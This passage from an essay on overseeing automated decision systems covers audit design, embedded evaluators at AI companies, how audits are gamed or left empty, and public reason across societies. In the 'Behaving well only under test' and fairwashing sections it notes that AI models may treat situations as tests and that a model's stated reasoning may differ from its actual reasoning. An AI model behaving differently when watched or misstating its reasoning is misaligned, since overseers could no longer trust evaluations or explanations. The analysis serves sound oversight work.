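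Some decisions may never enter the system. Staff could approve loans for their friends without making commitments for those decisions, and every published proof would still be valid. An auditor could catch this by comparing the number of published approvals with the number of loans on the bank's books, much as election officials compare the number of votes cast with the number of people who signed in.

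The conflict between a secret rule and public reason is harder to resolve, because the taxpayer can't judge reasons that she isn't allowed to see. The agency could help a little by proving that the rule has particular properties, such as that it ignores religion and nationality, and that no postal code can trigger an audit by itself. She could then rule out some bad reasons, but she still wouldn't know the actual ones.

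How much secrecy is acceptable should depend on what disclosure would damage. A bank whose rule is based on repayment history has a weaker case for secrecy than a tax agency, because the main way to "game" that rule is to repay debts. Even justified secrecy can be temporary. The tax agency could open each year's commitment once it has retired the rule, so that taxpayers could learn, a few years late, why it had selected them. The agency would probably object that it still uses many of the same warning signs for tax evasion, in which case it could publish those it has dropped and let a court or an independent reviewer see the rest.

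## Dividing responsibility for oversight

A cryptographic proof can show that a tax agency applied its sealed rule, but someone has to check the proof and act if it fails. A lender's record of why it chose a fairness measure is not much use if only the people who wrote it read it. Writing the procedure, carrying it out and checking the result are separate tasks, and giving all three to any one party causes problems.

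### Ethics as a Service

Morley and colleagues describe two arrangements that they considered normal in 2021. In the first, a company's developers write their own principles, choose their own process and audit themselves. They know the product well, but they can loosen any rule that gets in their way. In the second, a third party dictates the principles and the process, then audits the company against them. The company can't change these rules, but they may fit its product badly, and its employees may stop thinking about ethics because that has become someone else's job.

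Morley and colleagues propose a division of labour that they call Ethics as a Service. An independent, multidisciplinary board writes the ethical code through discussion with the people affected. It also sets the process for each stage of development, supplies a range of tools that have proved effective, and audits the company. The company's employees decide what each principle means for a particular product, choose among the tools, and publicly document what they decided, when and why.

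The name comes from cloud computing, where a customer can rent finished software, rent bare machines and do the rest itself, or rent a platform, where the provider runs the basic systems and the customer builds its own application on top. The board resembles the platform's provider. The comparison explains who does which task, but it is misleading about power, because a cloud provider works for its customer and loses the contract if the customer is unhappy. A board in that position would be reluctant to report anything serious.

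The board is supposed to audit the whole company's behaviour as well as the finished product. The makers of the hospital software might follow every step of the process and still pay their sales staff to push the software into wards where nobody has tested it, which an audit of the product alone would miss.

Sharing responsibility should also limit the damage when one party fails. Suppose the developers, an internal auditor and the board each overlook one serious fault in five. If they do so independently, all three will miss only one in 125. But if the auditor and the board both rely on the developers' description of the data, they will tend to miss the same faults, and all three could miss close to one in five. The board therefore needs its own sources of information, such as complaints from patients.

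Having the board both write the process and audit it looks unwise, because the board would then have a reason to report that the process works. Morley and colleagues raise this problem but don't settle it. Giving the audit to a separate body would cost more, but it seems the better choice for any system that could do serious harm.

When Morley and colleagues published the proposal, Digital Catapult was running a partial pilot that combined the ethics framework, consultations with start-ups and an independent advisory board. Morley and colleagues had no results to report yet, and their description of the pilot does not mention audits of the companies' conduct. Start-ups would probably find audits the hardest part to accept. They asked anyone who ran a similar pilot to publish its failures as well as its successes.

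### What each stage should check

Morley and colleagues leave the details of validation, verification and evaluation to the board. For the hospital software, the board might require the following:

| Stage | What to examine | What record to leave | What should halt the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, before anyone builds the system | How nurses find urgent cases now, whether software would help, whom it could harm, and whether a simpler remedy would do | A signed decision to go ahead, with the alternatives and the objections of the people consulted | The product would breach a substantive limit, or the company has no answer to a serious objection to its purpose |
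| Verification, during development | Whether the model meets the standards fixed earlier, and whether the developers followed the process | Dated versions of the data, the model and all tests, including the failed ones | The model misses a threshold, or the records for a step are missing |
| Evaluation, after release | Missed emergencies and false alarms on each ward, complaints, and any new uses of the software | Regular reports, a log of incidents, and a note of every update | Errors exceed the agreed limit, a grave incident has no explanation, or a hospital uses the software for something the board has not approved |

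Stopping a project costs least at the validation stage. Mökander's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, cites an estimate that a bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix during testing than during design. A mistake about the system's purpose is probably worse, since the developers may have to abandon the work.

Verification is difficult because many software teams change their product every few weeks, so the results of an inspection soon apply to a version that nobody uses. Mökander suggests methods that take snapshots of a system as it develops. He also recommends controlled releases, because laboratory tests only partly predict how a system will behave in use. The hospital software could start on two wards, for example. If the software keeps learning after release, the company will have to keep checking what it does and whom it affects.

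It is better if a project halts automatically when it meets a condition the company wrote down beforehand. Otherwise, whoever objects has to persuade a meeting to stop it, perhaps a week before the release date. The company could still argue for a restart, but someone outside the project should have to agree.

Halting the software may also harm patients if it catches emergencies that nurses miss. The plan for a halt should therefore include a fallback, such as the last approved version or extra nurses.

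### Internal and external auditors

Internal auditors, who work for the company but not on the project, can read the project's files and question their colleagues. External auditors often see only what the company shows them, and privacy law or trade secrets may prevent it from showing more. Without data on applicants' ethnicity, for instance, an auditor cannot tell whether a lending model treats ethnic groups differently.

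External auditors are usually more independent than internal ones, who depend on the company for their careers and may share its assumptions. But an outside firm that the company pays also has a reason to be lenient if it hopes for another contract. Mökander notes that both kinds of auditor face doubts about their objectivity. He considers a public regulator more plausible, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which tests and approves medicines before doctors can prescribe them.

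External audits typically happen after release, when the system may already have hurt someone, whereas internal auditors can take part from the first design meeting. An internal team is a permanent expense, while an external audit requires a fee and employees' time. Both are harder for small companies to afford, which is another reason to scale oversight to risk.

A company can use both internal and external auditors. Internal auditors could follow each project and keep the records, and an external auditor could then choose a sample of projects and test whether the records are accurate. A case at the drug company AstraZeneca illustrates why it matters that the external auditor chooses the sample.

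### The audit at AstraZeneca

Mökander, who also co-wrote the 2021 proposal, observed AstraZeneca from November 2020 to December 2021 as it prepared for and went through an audit of its use of AI. He attended weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some of them more than once. The company uses AI for tasks such as searching for new drugs, analysing medical images and sorting reports of side effects.

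The audit used the ethical principles AstraZeneca had published in November 2020 as its standard. An outside firm, which Mökander could not name because of a confidentiality agreement, examined how the company governed AI in general and then selected projects in depth. The auditors interviewed staff and read documents. Some employees were surprised that they did not test any models, and one said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

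The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, equivalent to three to four people working full-time. AstraZeneca, with more than 76,000 employees, could easily spare them, but the same audit would occupy most of a five-person start-up for over three months. The 2,000 hours also exclude preparation, which involved about four full-time staff working on AI governance during 2020 and 2021.

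The obstacles were mostly ordinary problems of running a large organisation:

- **Scope.** People disagreed about which systems counted as AI. One manager insisted that his team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistical techniques. AstraZeneca eventually listed examples instead of writing a definition. A statistical test that a researcher runs during data analysis was outside the rules, but an automated test that assigns patients to groups in a clinical trial was inside them.
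- **Consistency.** The company's divisions operate independently and had different ideas of risk. Research staff thought of patients and their data, while sales staff thought of money and contracts.
- **Suppliers.** The auditors could ask how AstraZeneca had collected its own training data, but not how its suppliers had collected theirs. One employee had asked a partner for the data and failed to get it. Mökander warns that strict rules for in-house systems alone could encourage a company to outsource its riskiest projects.
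- **Communication.** It took over six months to write the principles and another year to introduce them across the business. Some employees had still not heard of the document that explained them when the audit began.

The problem with scope also weakened the audit. Because AstraZeneca had no complete inventory of its AI systems, the auditors relied on the business to identify projects for the in-depth reviews. The thesis gives no evidence that managers hid their worst projects, but if they had, the auditors would have had no list to check against.

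Mökander did see benefits. The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up ways to follow them. Open questions also produced better information than a checklist would have, because the auditors could follow up on the answers. But one employee worried that people were preparing for the audit instead of trying to do the right thing.

The study shows that a large company can carry out such an audit, and roughly what it takes. Mökander deliberately did not try to measure whether the audit made any AI system safer or fairer. AstraZeneca funded his doctorate, and he discloses this along with the steps he took to remain independent.

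The AstraZeneca audit is only a partial test of Ethics as a Service. The company wrote its own principles after consulting employees and outside experts, and it set up an internal board to review risky uses. The audit was meant for the company's own decision-makers. In effect, AstraZeneca governed itself and paid an outsider to check, which falls short of what Ethics as a Service proposes, although many companies did less in 2021.

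### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic, which develops some of the most advanced AI models, now lets outside evaluators work within the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that assesses such models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The following details come from *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site. Six METR employees have company hardware, desks and the use of internal systems. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It withholds a few kinds of information, including customers' data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of its models. METR's other employees are kept separate from the team's work.

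The team can watch a model during training, which removes much of the usual disadvantage external auditors have in access and timing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what access can reveal. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

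In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator who saw only the public report would have had much less information.

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, but that questions remain about the field's independence and the state of its science. Anthropic hopes eventually to have several evaluators with METR's level of access, each publishing its own analysis. That would make it harder for one friendly evaluator to shape how the company is judged. But if each evaluator looked at only part of the company, they could all miss serious problems. Morley and colleagues made a similar complaint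 about external audits, which they said examine parts of a system and miss the whole.

In September, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. However, as 春夏冬 notes, the industry has no common standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, so each company settles these terms with its own evaluators.

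These evaluators do only part of the work that the 2021 proposal gives to the board. They examine what a company does, but the company still writes its own code and process.

### Who appoints the overseer, and who pays

Morley and colleagues left open several questions about the board, including how to select its members, whether to pay them, and who decides to stop a harmful project. The same questions apply to the evaluators of 2026.

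Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank does not choose its examiner and cannot dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and too little independence. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw.

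The point about authority seems right. The point about independence is less clear, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. But friendship with the people under review may still influence an evaluator in ways that don't show in a published disagreement, so it would be safer for someone other than the company to choose the evaluator.

Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in it and not depend on it financially, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to act as another embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. No such fund exists yet, so Anthropic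 is discussing trials that METR and other nonprofits would pay for themselves. Those trials would avoid one conflict of interest but limit oversight to what donors will support.

An unpaid ethics board is no better, because only people with money or a generous employer could afford to serve. That would probably exclude the patients and nurses who know most about the hospital software.

### Who may publish

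The 2021 proposal does not specify who may publish an audit, because it relies on companies to document their decisions publicly. In practice, the right to publish audits has become one of the main points of negotiation.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish. In the upper two, they can publish without approval, and Anthropic can require them to remove only kinds of information agreed on beforehand. METR is in the top tier. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides whether a passage contains such information. Evaluators may say publicly whether they think a removal was justified.

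Formal rights are a poor guide to how much the public learns. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block it altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers published the unwelcome conclusion that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards.

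The next month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it had announced in October. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

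Anthropic's reason may well be sound, since few people worried about the pace of AI would want to help speed it up. But a company seeking profit would also want to hide the same facts from its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led the company to cut a particular fact.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra thinks that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly, so evaluators need to produce evidence as well as check it. Publishing the evidence also lets other scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient one. When evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator who did not work on the report could read the redacted passages and say whether they support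 the report's conclusions.

### Who can stop a project

The 2021 proposal leaves open how to divide responsibility for oversight, and the arrangements companies have tried since do not settle the question. AstraZeneca's auditors reported to the company's managers. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous but cannot stop Anthropic from releasing it. Anthropic states that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

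Publicity can put pressure on a company, especially if customers or legislators are listening, but it works slowly. A company could go further by signing an agreement to pause a release after certain findings until the evaluator confirms that the company has fixed the problem. The agreement would need a penalty for ignoring it and a rule that the company cannot dismiss the evaluator during a pause. For systems that could cause grave and irreversible harm, a public authority should probably hold the power to stop a release, since a private agreement binds only the companies willing to sign one.

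Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators. EconoTimes reports that the proposal will cover the evaluators' funding, access and independence, but does not mention a power to halt a project.

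## Recognising a procedure that is gamed or empty

An evaluator with the power to stop a project still has to notice that something is wrong with it, and the paperwork may not show it. For example, two lenders could have files that look the same, each recording that the lender consulted applicants, chose a fairness measure, tested its model and published the results. Suppose the first lender tried several measures and published the one that made its model look best. The second did everything in good faith, but its managers had already decided to release the model whatever the results.

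The first lender gamed the procedure by following its rules in a way that defeated its purpose. The second lender's procedure was empty, because everyone followed it sincerely and nothing changed. These failures need different remedies. Looking for cheating would not help at the second lender, where nobody cheated. If a regulator made the first lender's release depend on its test results without also controlling how it chose its tests, the lender would have even more reason to manipulate them.

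### Trying tests until one passes

A company with only a few fairness tests to choose from can often get a flattering result without saying anything false, by publishing only a test its model passed. Morley and colleagues concede that a company's stated reasons for its choice may not be the real ones. Suppose a lending model is bad enough to fail any given test with probability 0.8, and the results of the tests are independent. TheModel's chance of passing at least one is 67 percent with five tests, 89 percent with ten (1 − 0.8^10), and 99 percent with twenty.

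Real fairness tests often use the same data, so their results are not independent. If a system had a 20 percent chance of passing each of ten tests, and the tests always agreed, trying all ten would leave the chance of a pass at 20 percent. But fairness measures often conflict, and a developer who knows how they conflict can choose one the system will pass without relying on luck.

The same thing can happen with the data or the model. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) calls this risk "discrimination-hacking", a term from earlier work. It is similar to how some scientists try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant.

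A lender should have to commit to its test before it sees any results, just as an official should have to commit to one lottery draw rather than rerun it until a friend wins. A lender that wants to use ten tests should publish all ten results, so that readers can see when a model failed most of them. It could also make each test stricter. To keep a bad model's chance of passing at least one of the ten tests down to 20 percent, each test should give it only about a 2.2 percent chance of passing.

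An outsider can look for a measure that changes between products without a recorded reason, or for records showing that a test was chosen after the first results. A model that passes only on an oddly specific group of applicants is also worth checking.

### Explaining an unfair model with a fair one

A company can also manipulate its explanations rather than its tests. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that prefers to lend to one demographic group. The bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have received the loan if her income were twice as high, but not that she would have received it if she had belonged to that group. She looks for a better job, unaware that she has grounds for a complaint.

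In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) automated this kind of deception to show how easy it was. They trained one model on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and another on Florida criminal records to predict whether an offender would reoffend within two years. They measured unfairness as the gap in how often the model made a particular prediction for men and women (income) or for two racial groups (reoffending).

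The researchers then wrote a program to search for short lists of if-then rules that a company could pass off as a summary of its model. The program penalised lists for disagreeing with the real model, for unfairness and for length. The researchers kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, and picked the one that agreed with it most often.

| Prediction | Gap in the real model | Gap in the explanation | Decisions on which they agree |
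|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 13 points | 5.8 points | 91% |
| Reoffending | 17 points | 8 points | 75% |

They also ran an auditing tool that ranks the characteristics behind a model's predictions. It ranked sex second for the real income model and last for the explanation.

Deceiving one person at a time was even easier. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected, each in a group of similar people where the model treated the sexes unequally. For every one of them, the program could find rules that led to the same rejection but showed no inequality within that group.

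An auditor should be suspicious of a summary that is wrong about one offender in four. Even the 91 percent agreement on income leaves plenty of room to hide discrimination. Suppose a model approves 150 of 500 men and 85 of 500 women, a gap of 13 points. An explanation that wrongly reported 65 more women as approved would show no gap and still agree with the model on 935 of 1,000 decisions.

The explanations from 2019 fitted new people slightly less well than the people they were made for, so an auditor might have caught the company by adding cases. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that a manipulated explanation can also cover later decisions about other people and even carry over to other models, which makes this check look less promising. They proposed measuring the danger by how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that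 closely match a model. If some look fair and others very unfair, an auditor shouldn't put much trust in the one the company chose.

The best remedy is to test the model itself. An auditor who can see only a summary should at least ask for the decisions on which the summary and the model disagree, and check whether they mostly concern one group. In the example, all 65 such decisions concern women. Explanations written by a language model need the same caution, since the argument the model states may differ from the one in its reasoning.

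### Behaving well only under test

Direct testing can also fail if the product can detect the test. For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

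In the Volkswagen emissions case, the laboratory measurements were accurate, so regulators would have learned nothing from repeating them or reading the paperwork more carefully. Researchers at West Virginia University began to expose the deception when they put measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. AI models now often treat a situation as a possible test, so their good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

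The Volkswagen case complicates the advice to fix tests in advance. Its engineers could write software to recognise the official test because they knew the test in detail. A company should therefore know beforehand what an auditor will measure and what result counts as failure, but not which cases she will use or when. The auditor could seal her test cases with a cryptographic commitment and open it afterwards, so that the company could confirm she had not picked them to make it fail. She should also compare the test results with a sample of decisions from ordinary use, because a large difference is the clearest sign of this kind of gaming.

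### How a hiring audit can mislead

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, gives outsiders an unusual chance to examine company audits. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use these tools.

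The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, in 44 reports, that employers and software vendors had posted by November 2024. A few of the audits could not have revealed anything about the tool. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when there is too little real data, and some audits used applicant scores that came from a random-number function. Scores generated at random, without using race or sex, will be about equal for every group, whatever the real tool does. In other test data, every group had exactly the same selection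 rate.

Three-quarters of the reports used real data, but in 83 percent of the audits the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool selected half of the men and 40 of 100 women, so that the women's selection rate was 0.8 times the men's, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.53 if the tool had rejected them all (40 of 150 women selected) and 1.2 if it had selected them all (90 of 150).

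Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published ratios and found that 70 percent of them could have been below 0.8. The calculation assumes an extreme case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 percent.

An audit can also be complete and accurate but measure the wrong thing. For a tool that scores applicants, the law requires the audit to report the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 applicants, 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25, and the employer doesn't have to publish it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also don't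 specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

It is hard to tell how much of this is gaming, because an honest auditor who follows the city's rules could produce some of the same flaws. The evidence that employers publish selectively is stronger. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues could not find a published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that several audit firms said they had clients who paid for a legally required audit and then declined to post it. An employer that posts a bad ratio may give evidence to people who want to sue it for discrimination. A lawsuit can cost far more than the fine for posting nothing, which *Null Compliance* puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

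Employers did not hide everything, however. Of the 116 audits, 53 percent included at least one ratio below 0.8.

### Complying without changing anything

Even if every employer in the city posted an honest and complete audit, an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.5 could keep using it. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, so the employer would have met all its obligations under that law. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, but somebody would have to bring a case.

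The law is meant to work through publicity. Job seekers are supposed to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, and employers are supposed to buy fairer tools to attract applicants and avoid investigation. *Null Compliance* tested the first part in late 2023 with 155 Cornell University students, who acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes looking for each employer's audit and notice. They often found neither, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. None of the reports explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who did understand a report might still need the job, and the employer generally did not have to offer her another way to apply.

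Of the 391 employers the students searched for, 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether the others were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one has to audit it. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision.

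An employer that has posted no audit might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might be waiting for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which a missing audit is not evidence of anything. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. That was a real change, but it doesn't show whether the people who took over the task were any fairer.

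The city could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. In June 2025 the head of the responsible agency told the city council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The agency took an "education-first approach" and had received few complaints. But few complaints are about as uninformative as missing audits, because applicants seldom know that software scored them, let alone that the law covers it.

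The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reported that December that the agency's enforcement of the law was "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the agency judged possible violations, it did not use its workbook for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, though both were available.

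The agency agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, with algorithmic decisions among the main targets. This could lead to more and better audits, but the agency still could not use Local Law 144 to make an employer give up a tool with a ratio of 0.5.

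Annual reporting did not prevent empty reports either. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could find 2024 successors to only 13. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones, and so to add no new information.

Fixing an empty procedure requires connecting its results to a decision. The city could require an employer whose ratio falls below a certain level to stop using the tool or publicly justify its use. It could also require every large employer to sign a short statement saying whether it uses such tools and, if it thinks the law does not apply, why not. An employer that published nothing would then be in breach, and investigators would have a specific claim to disprove if a statement were false.

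### Rituals and symbols

People complained about empty audits long before anyone audited AI. *The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, examines how auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't easily judge medical care or teaching, so they tend to check whether the organisation has a system for monitoring its own work. A hospital can therefore get a good report for its records even if its patients receive poor care. Power called such audits "rituals of verification", which reassure the public more than they inform it. He observed that when an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually respond by demanding more auditing.

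The AstraZeneca audit, which tested no models, is partly open to this criticism, though it did get managers talking about the company's principles.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws, which banned discrimination but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Many employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these helped, and the people who ran them often believed in them, but an employer could have all of them and still hire much as before. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that judges gradually came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, without looking closely at whether they worked.

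Her argument suggests a danger for the 2021 proposal. If courts began to accept an ethics board and an annual review as proof that a lender had treated people fairly, a rejected applicant might be worse off than if the lender had neither, because the applicant would have to overcome the lender's good record as well as prove their own case.

*What is AI Ethics?* (Alpsancar, 2023) gives a different explanation for why procedures become empty. Companies divide ethical work into setting rules, following them in design, and checking compliance. All three need judgement, for example about whose values count and what a principle means in a new situation. But companies leave employees little room to exercise it, and ethics staff cannot act against the company's commercial interests. Everyone can then easily do their part without anyone asking whether the company should build the product.

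This criticism only partly applies to Morley and colleagues. They describe ethics as a reflective process that should help developers notice their own biases, and they warn that tools can create a false sense of security. Their validation stage is also a natural time to ask whether to build the product, but scheduling that discussion does not help much if everyone who attends knows which answer the company wants.

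Alpsancar collects several suggestions for making room for reflection. Developers can treat their interpretation of a value as a hypothesis and test it in a real situation. Society can introduce a new technology as a provisional experiment, with time to find out how it affects different groups. Employees who raise objections need protection from the retaliation many whistleblowers face. A company could also ask someone with no stake in a project to argue against it at the validation stage, and require the project's leaders to answer in writing.

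### What defenders of procedure can say

Defenders can reply that people game fixed standards too. Volkswagen cheated on a legal numerical limit. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution in which regulated firms and outside auditors reported false data, and other research that found biased measurements where local politicians could influence where monitors were placed. The four-fifths rule similarly gives employers a reason to aim for a ratio just above 0.8.

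Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests even though the limit was fixed, so an inflexible standard does not by itself prevent cheating. But the limit also helped to expose the company, because researchers could compare their road measurements with a number that Volkswagen had not chosen. If Volkswagen had been free to define "clean" for each model of car, the researchers would have found the same pollution, but the company could have argued that it had broken no rule. A procedure that lets a company set its own standard should therefore require the company to publish that standard before release and stick to it.

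The other reply is that a recorded procedure leaves evidence, which a bare principle does not. If New York had only asked employers to pledge to hire fairly, nobody would have had anything to recheck. Because the law made employers publish, Gerchick and colleagues could find that some scores were random numbers, and the Comptroller's staff could find problems the agency had missed.

The reply is convincing about gaming, provided that the evidence survives and somebody competent examines it, but neither is certain. Some employers and auditors erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers keep every past audit online and also send it to a public repository, which would stop them from quietly changing the results. Access to the audits does not guarantee competent examination either, since the city agency had the same 32 audits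 as the Comptroller's staff.

Evidence helps much less when a procedure is empty than when it is gamed. If a procedure could not have changed anything, a perfect record of it shows only that people spent time on it. The record may even do harm by reassuring the public. When Local Law 144 took effect, some journalists reported that it made companies prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, although the law requires no such proof.

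The cases suggest that defenders are right to prefer a recorded procedure to a bare principle, but that they should not count the records themselves as a success. Whether the procedure affects decisions matters more. Amsterdam's decision to abandon its welfare model is better evidence of a working procedure than completed forms are.

### Questions to ask

A regulator, journalist or new board member could use these questions to examine a company's procedure:

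1. Did the company fix its measures and thresholds before it saw any results, and can it prove the date?
2. Can outsiders see every test that the company ran, including the ones that the system failed?
3. Did the auditor test the system itself, on cases the company could not predict, or only read the company's description of it?
4. Do the results in ordinary use match the results under test?
5. Who decides whether the procedure applies to a system, and must they publish a reason when they decide that it doesn't?
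6. What has to happen if the system fails, and who can make it happen against the wishes of the project's managers?
7. Has a complaint from a person affected by the system ever changed a decision or a rule?
8. Has the procedure ever stopped or altered a project? The company should give examples, and say how many projects went through unchanged. If one project in ten needs a change, the chance that 30 in a row need none is only about 4 percent.

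## Using the same procedure in different societies

A regulator in Nairobi, Brussels or Beijing could put those eight questions to a company. Morley and colleagues wrote that procedural regularity and public reason "can be adapted and shared across contexts and societies". They expected the standards to vary, because what people find acceptable in Europe may not be acceptable to people in Asia. But they didn't test the claim abroad. A company could follow every step in another country and still find that people there reject its reasons, or that nobody there can question it.

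### Steps, reasons and results

Suppose a company sells governments software that decides which elderly people need help with their living costs. The company follows the same steps in each country, from consulting the people affected to publishing its reasons. In one country, most people believe grown children should support their parents, so the software counts the children's income, as South Korea's main welfare scheme did for about two decades. In a second country, most people think the state owes support to each person separately, so the software ignores the children's income. A woman estranged from her rich son would get help only in the second country.

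The 2021 proposal allows societies using the same procedure to reach opposite results, but it is less clear whether the reasons they accept can also differ. "Your son should pay" may satisfy most people in a country with strong family duties, while people elsewhere may not consider it an answer at all.

A company can also carry out a step without achieving its purpose. If people who criticise the software at the consultation risk losing their benefits, the company is unlikely to find out what people really think.

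Two countries may reach the same result for different reasons. Both might forbid the software to use medical records, one to protect privacy and the other to preserve patients' trust in their doctors. A checklist that works in ten countries is therefore weak evidence that people there accept the same justifications.

### What societies can agree on

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls imagines a country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices. It tolerates other religions, respects basic human rights and does not attack its neighbours. It consults people through the groups they belong to, and its officials must listen to dissenters and reply sincerely. Rawls thinks liberal societies should deal with Kazanistan as an equal, even though it does not treat its own members as equal citizens.

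Public reason between societies therefore has fewer shared principles to rely on than public reason within a liberal society. A liberal government can't base its case to Kazanistan on the freedom and equality of citizens, because Kazanistan does not accept that idea. It can appeal to principles that both accept, such as keeping treaties, staying out of each other's affairs and respecting human rights. Rawls's short list of these rights covers life, freedom from slavery, some freedom of conscience, personal property, and having similar cases treated alike.

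The requirement to treat similar cases alike is close to procedural regularity. On Rawls's account, then, a tax agency in Kazanistan must apply its rules consistently and reply to dissenters, but it need not give people reasons they could accept as free and equal citizens. If he is right, many more societies can share procedural regularity than can share public reason.

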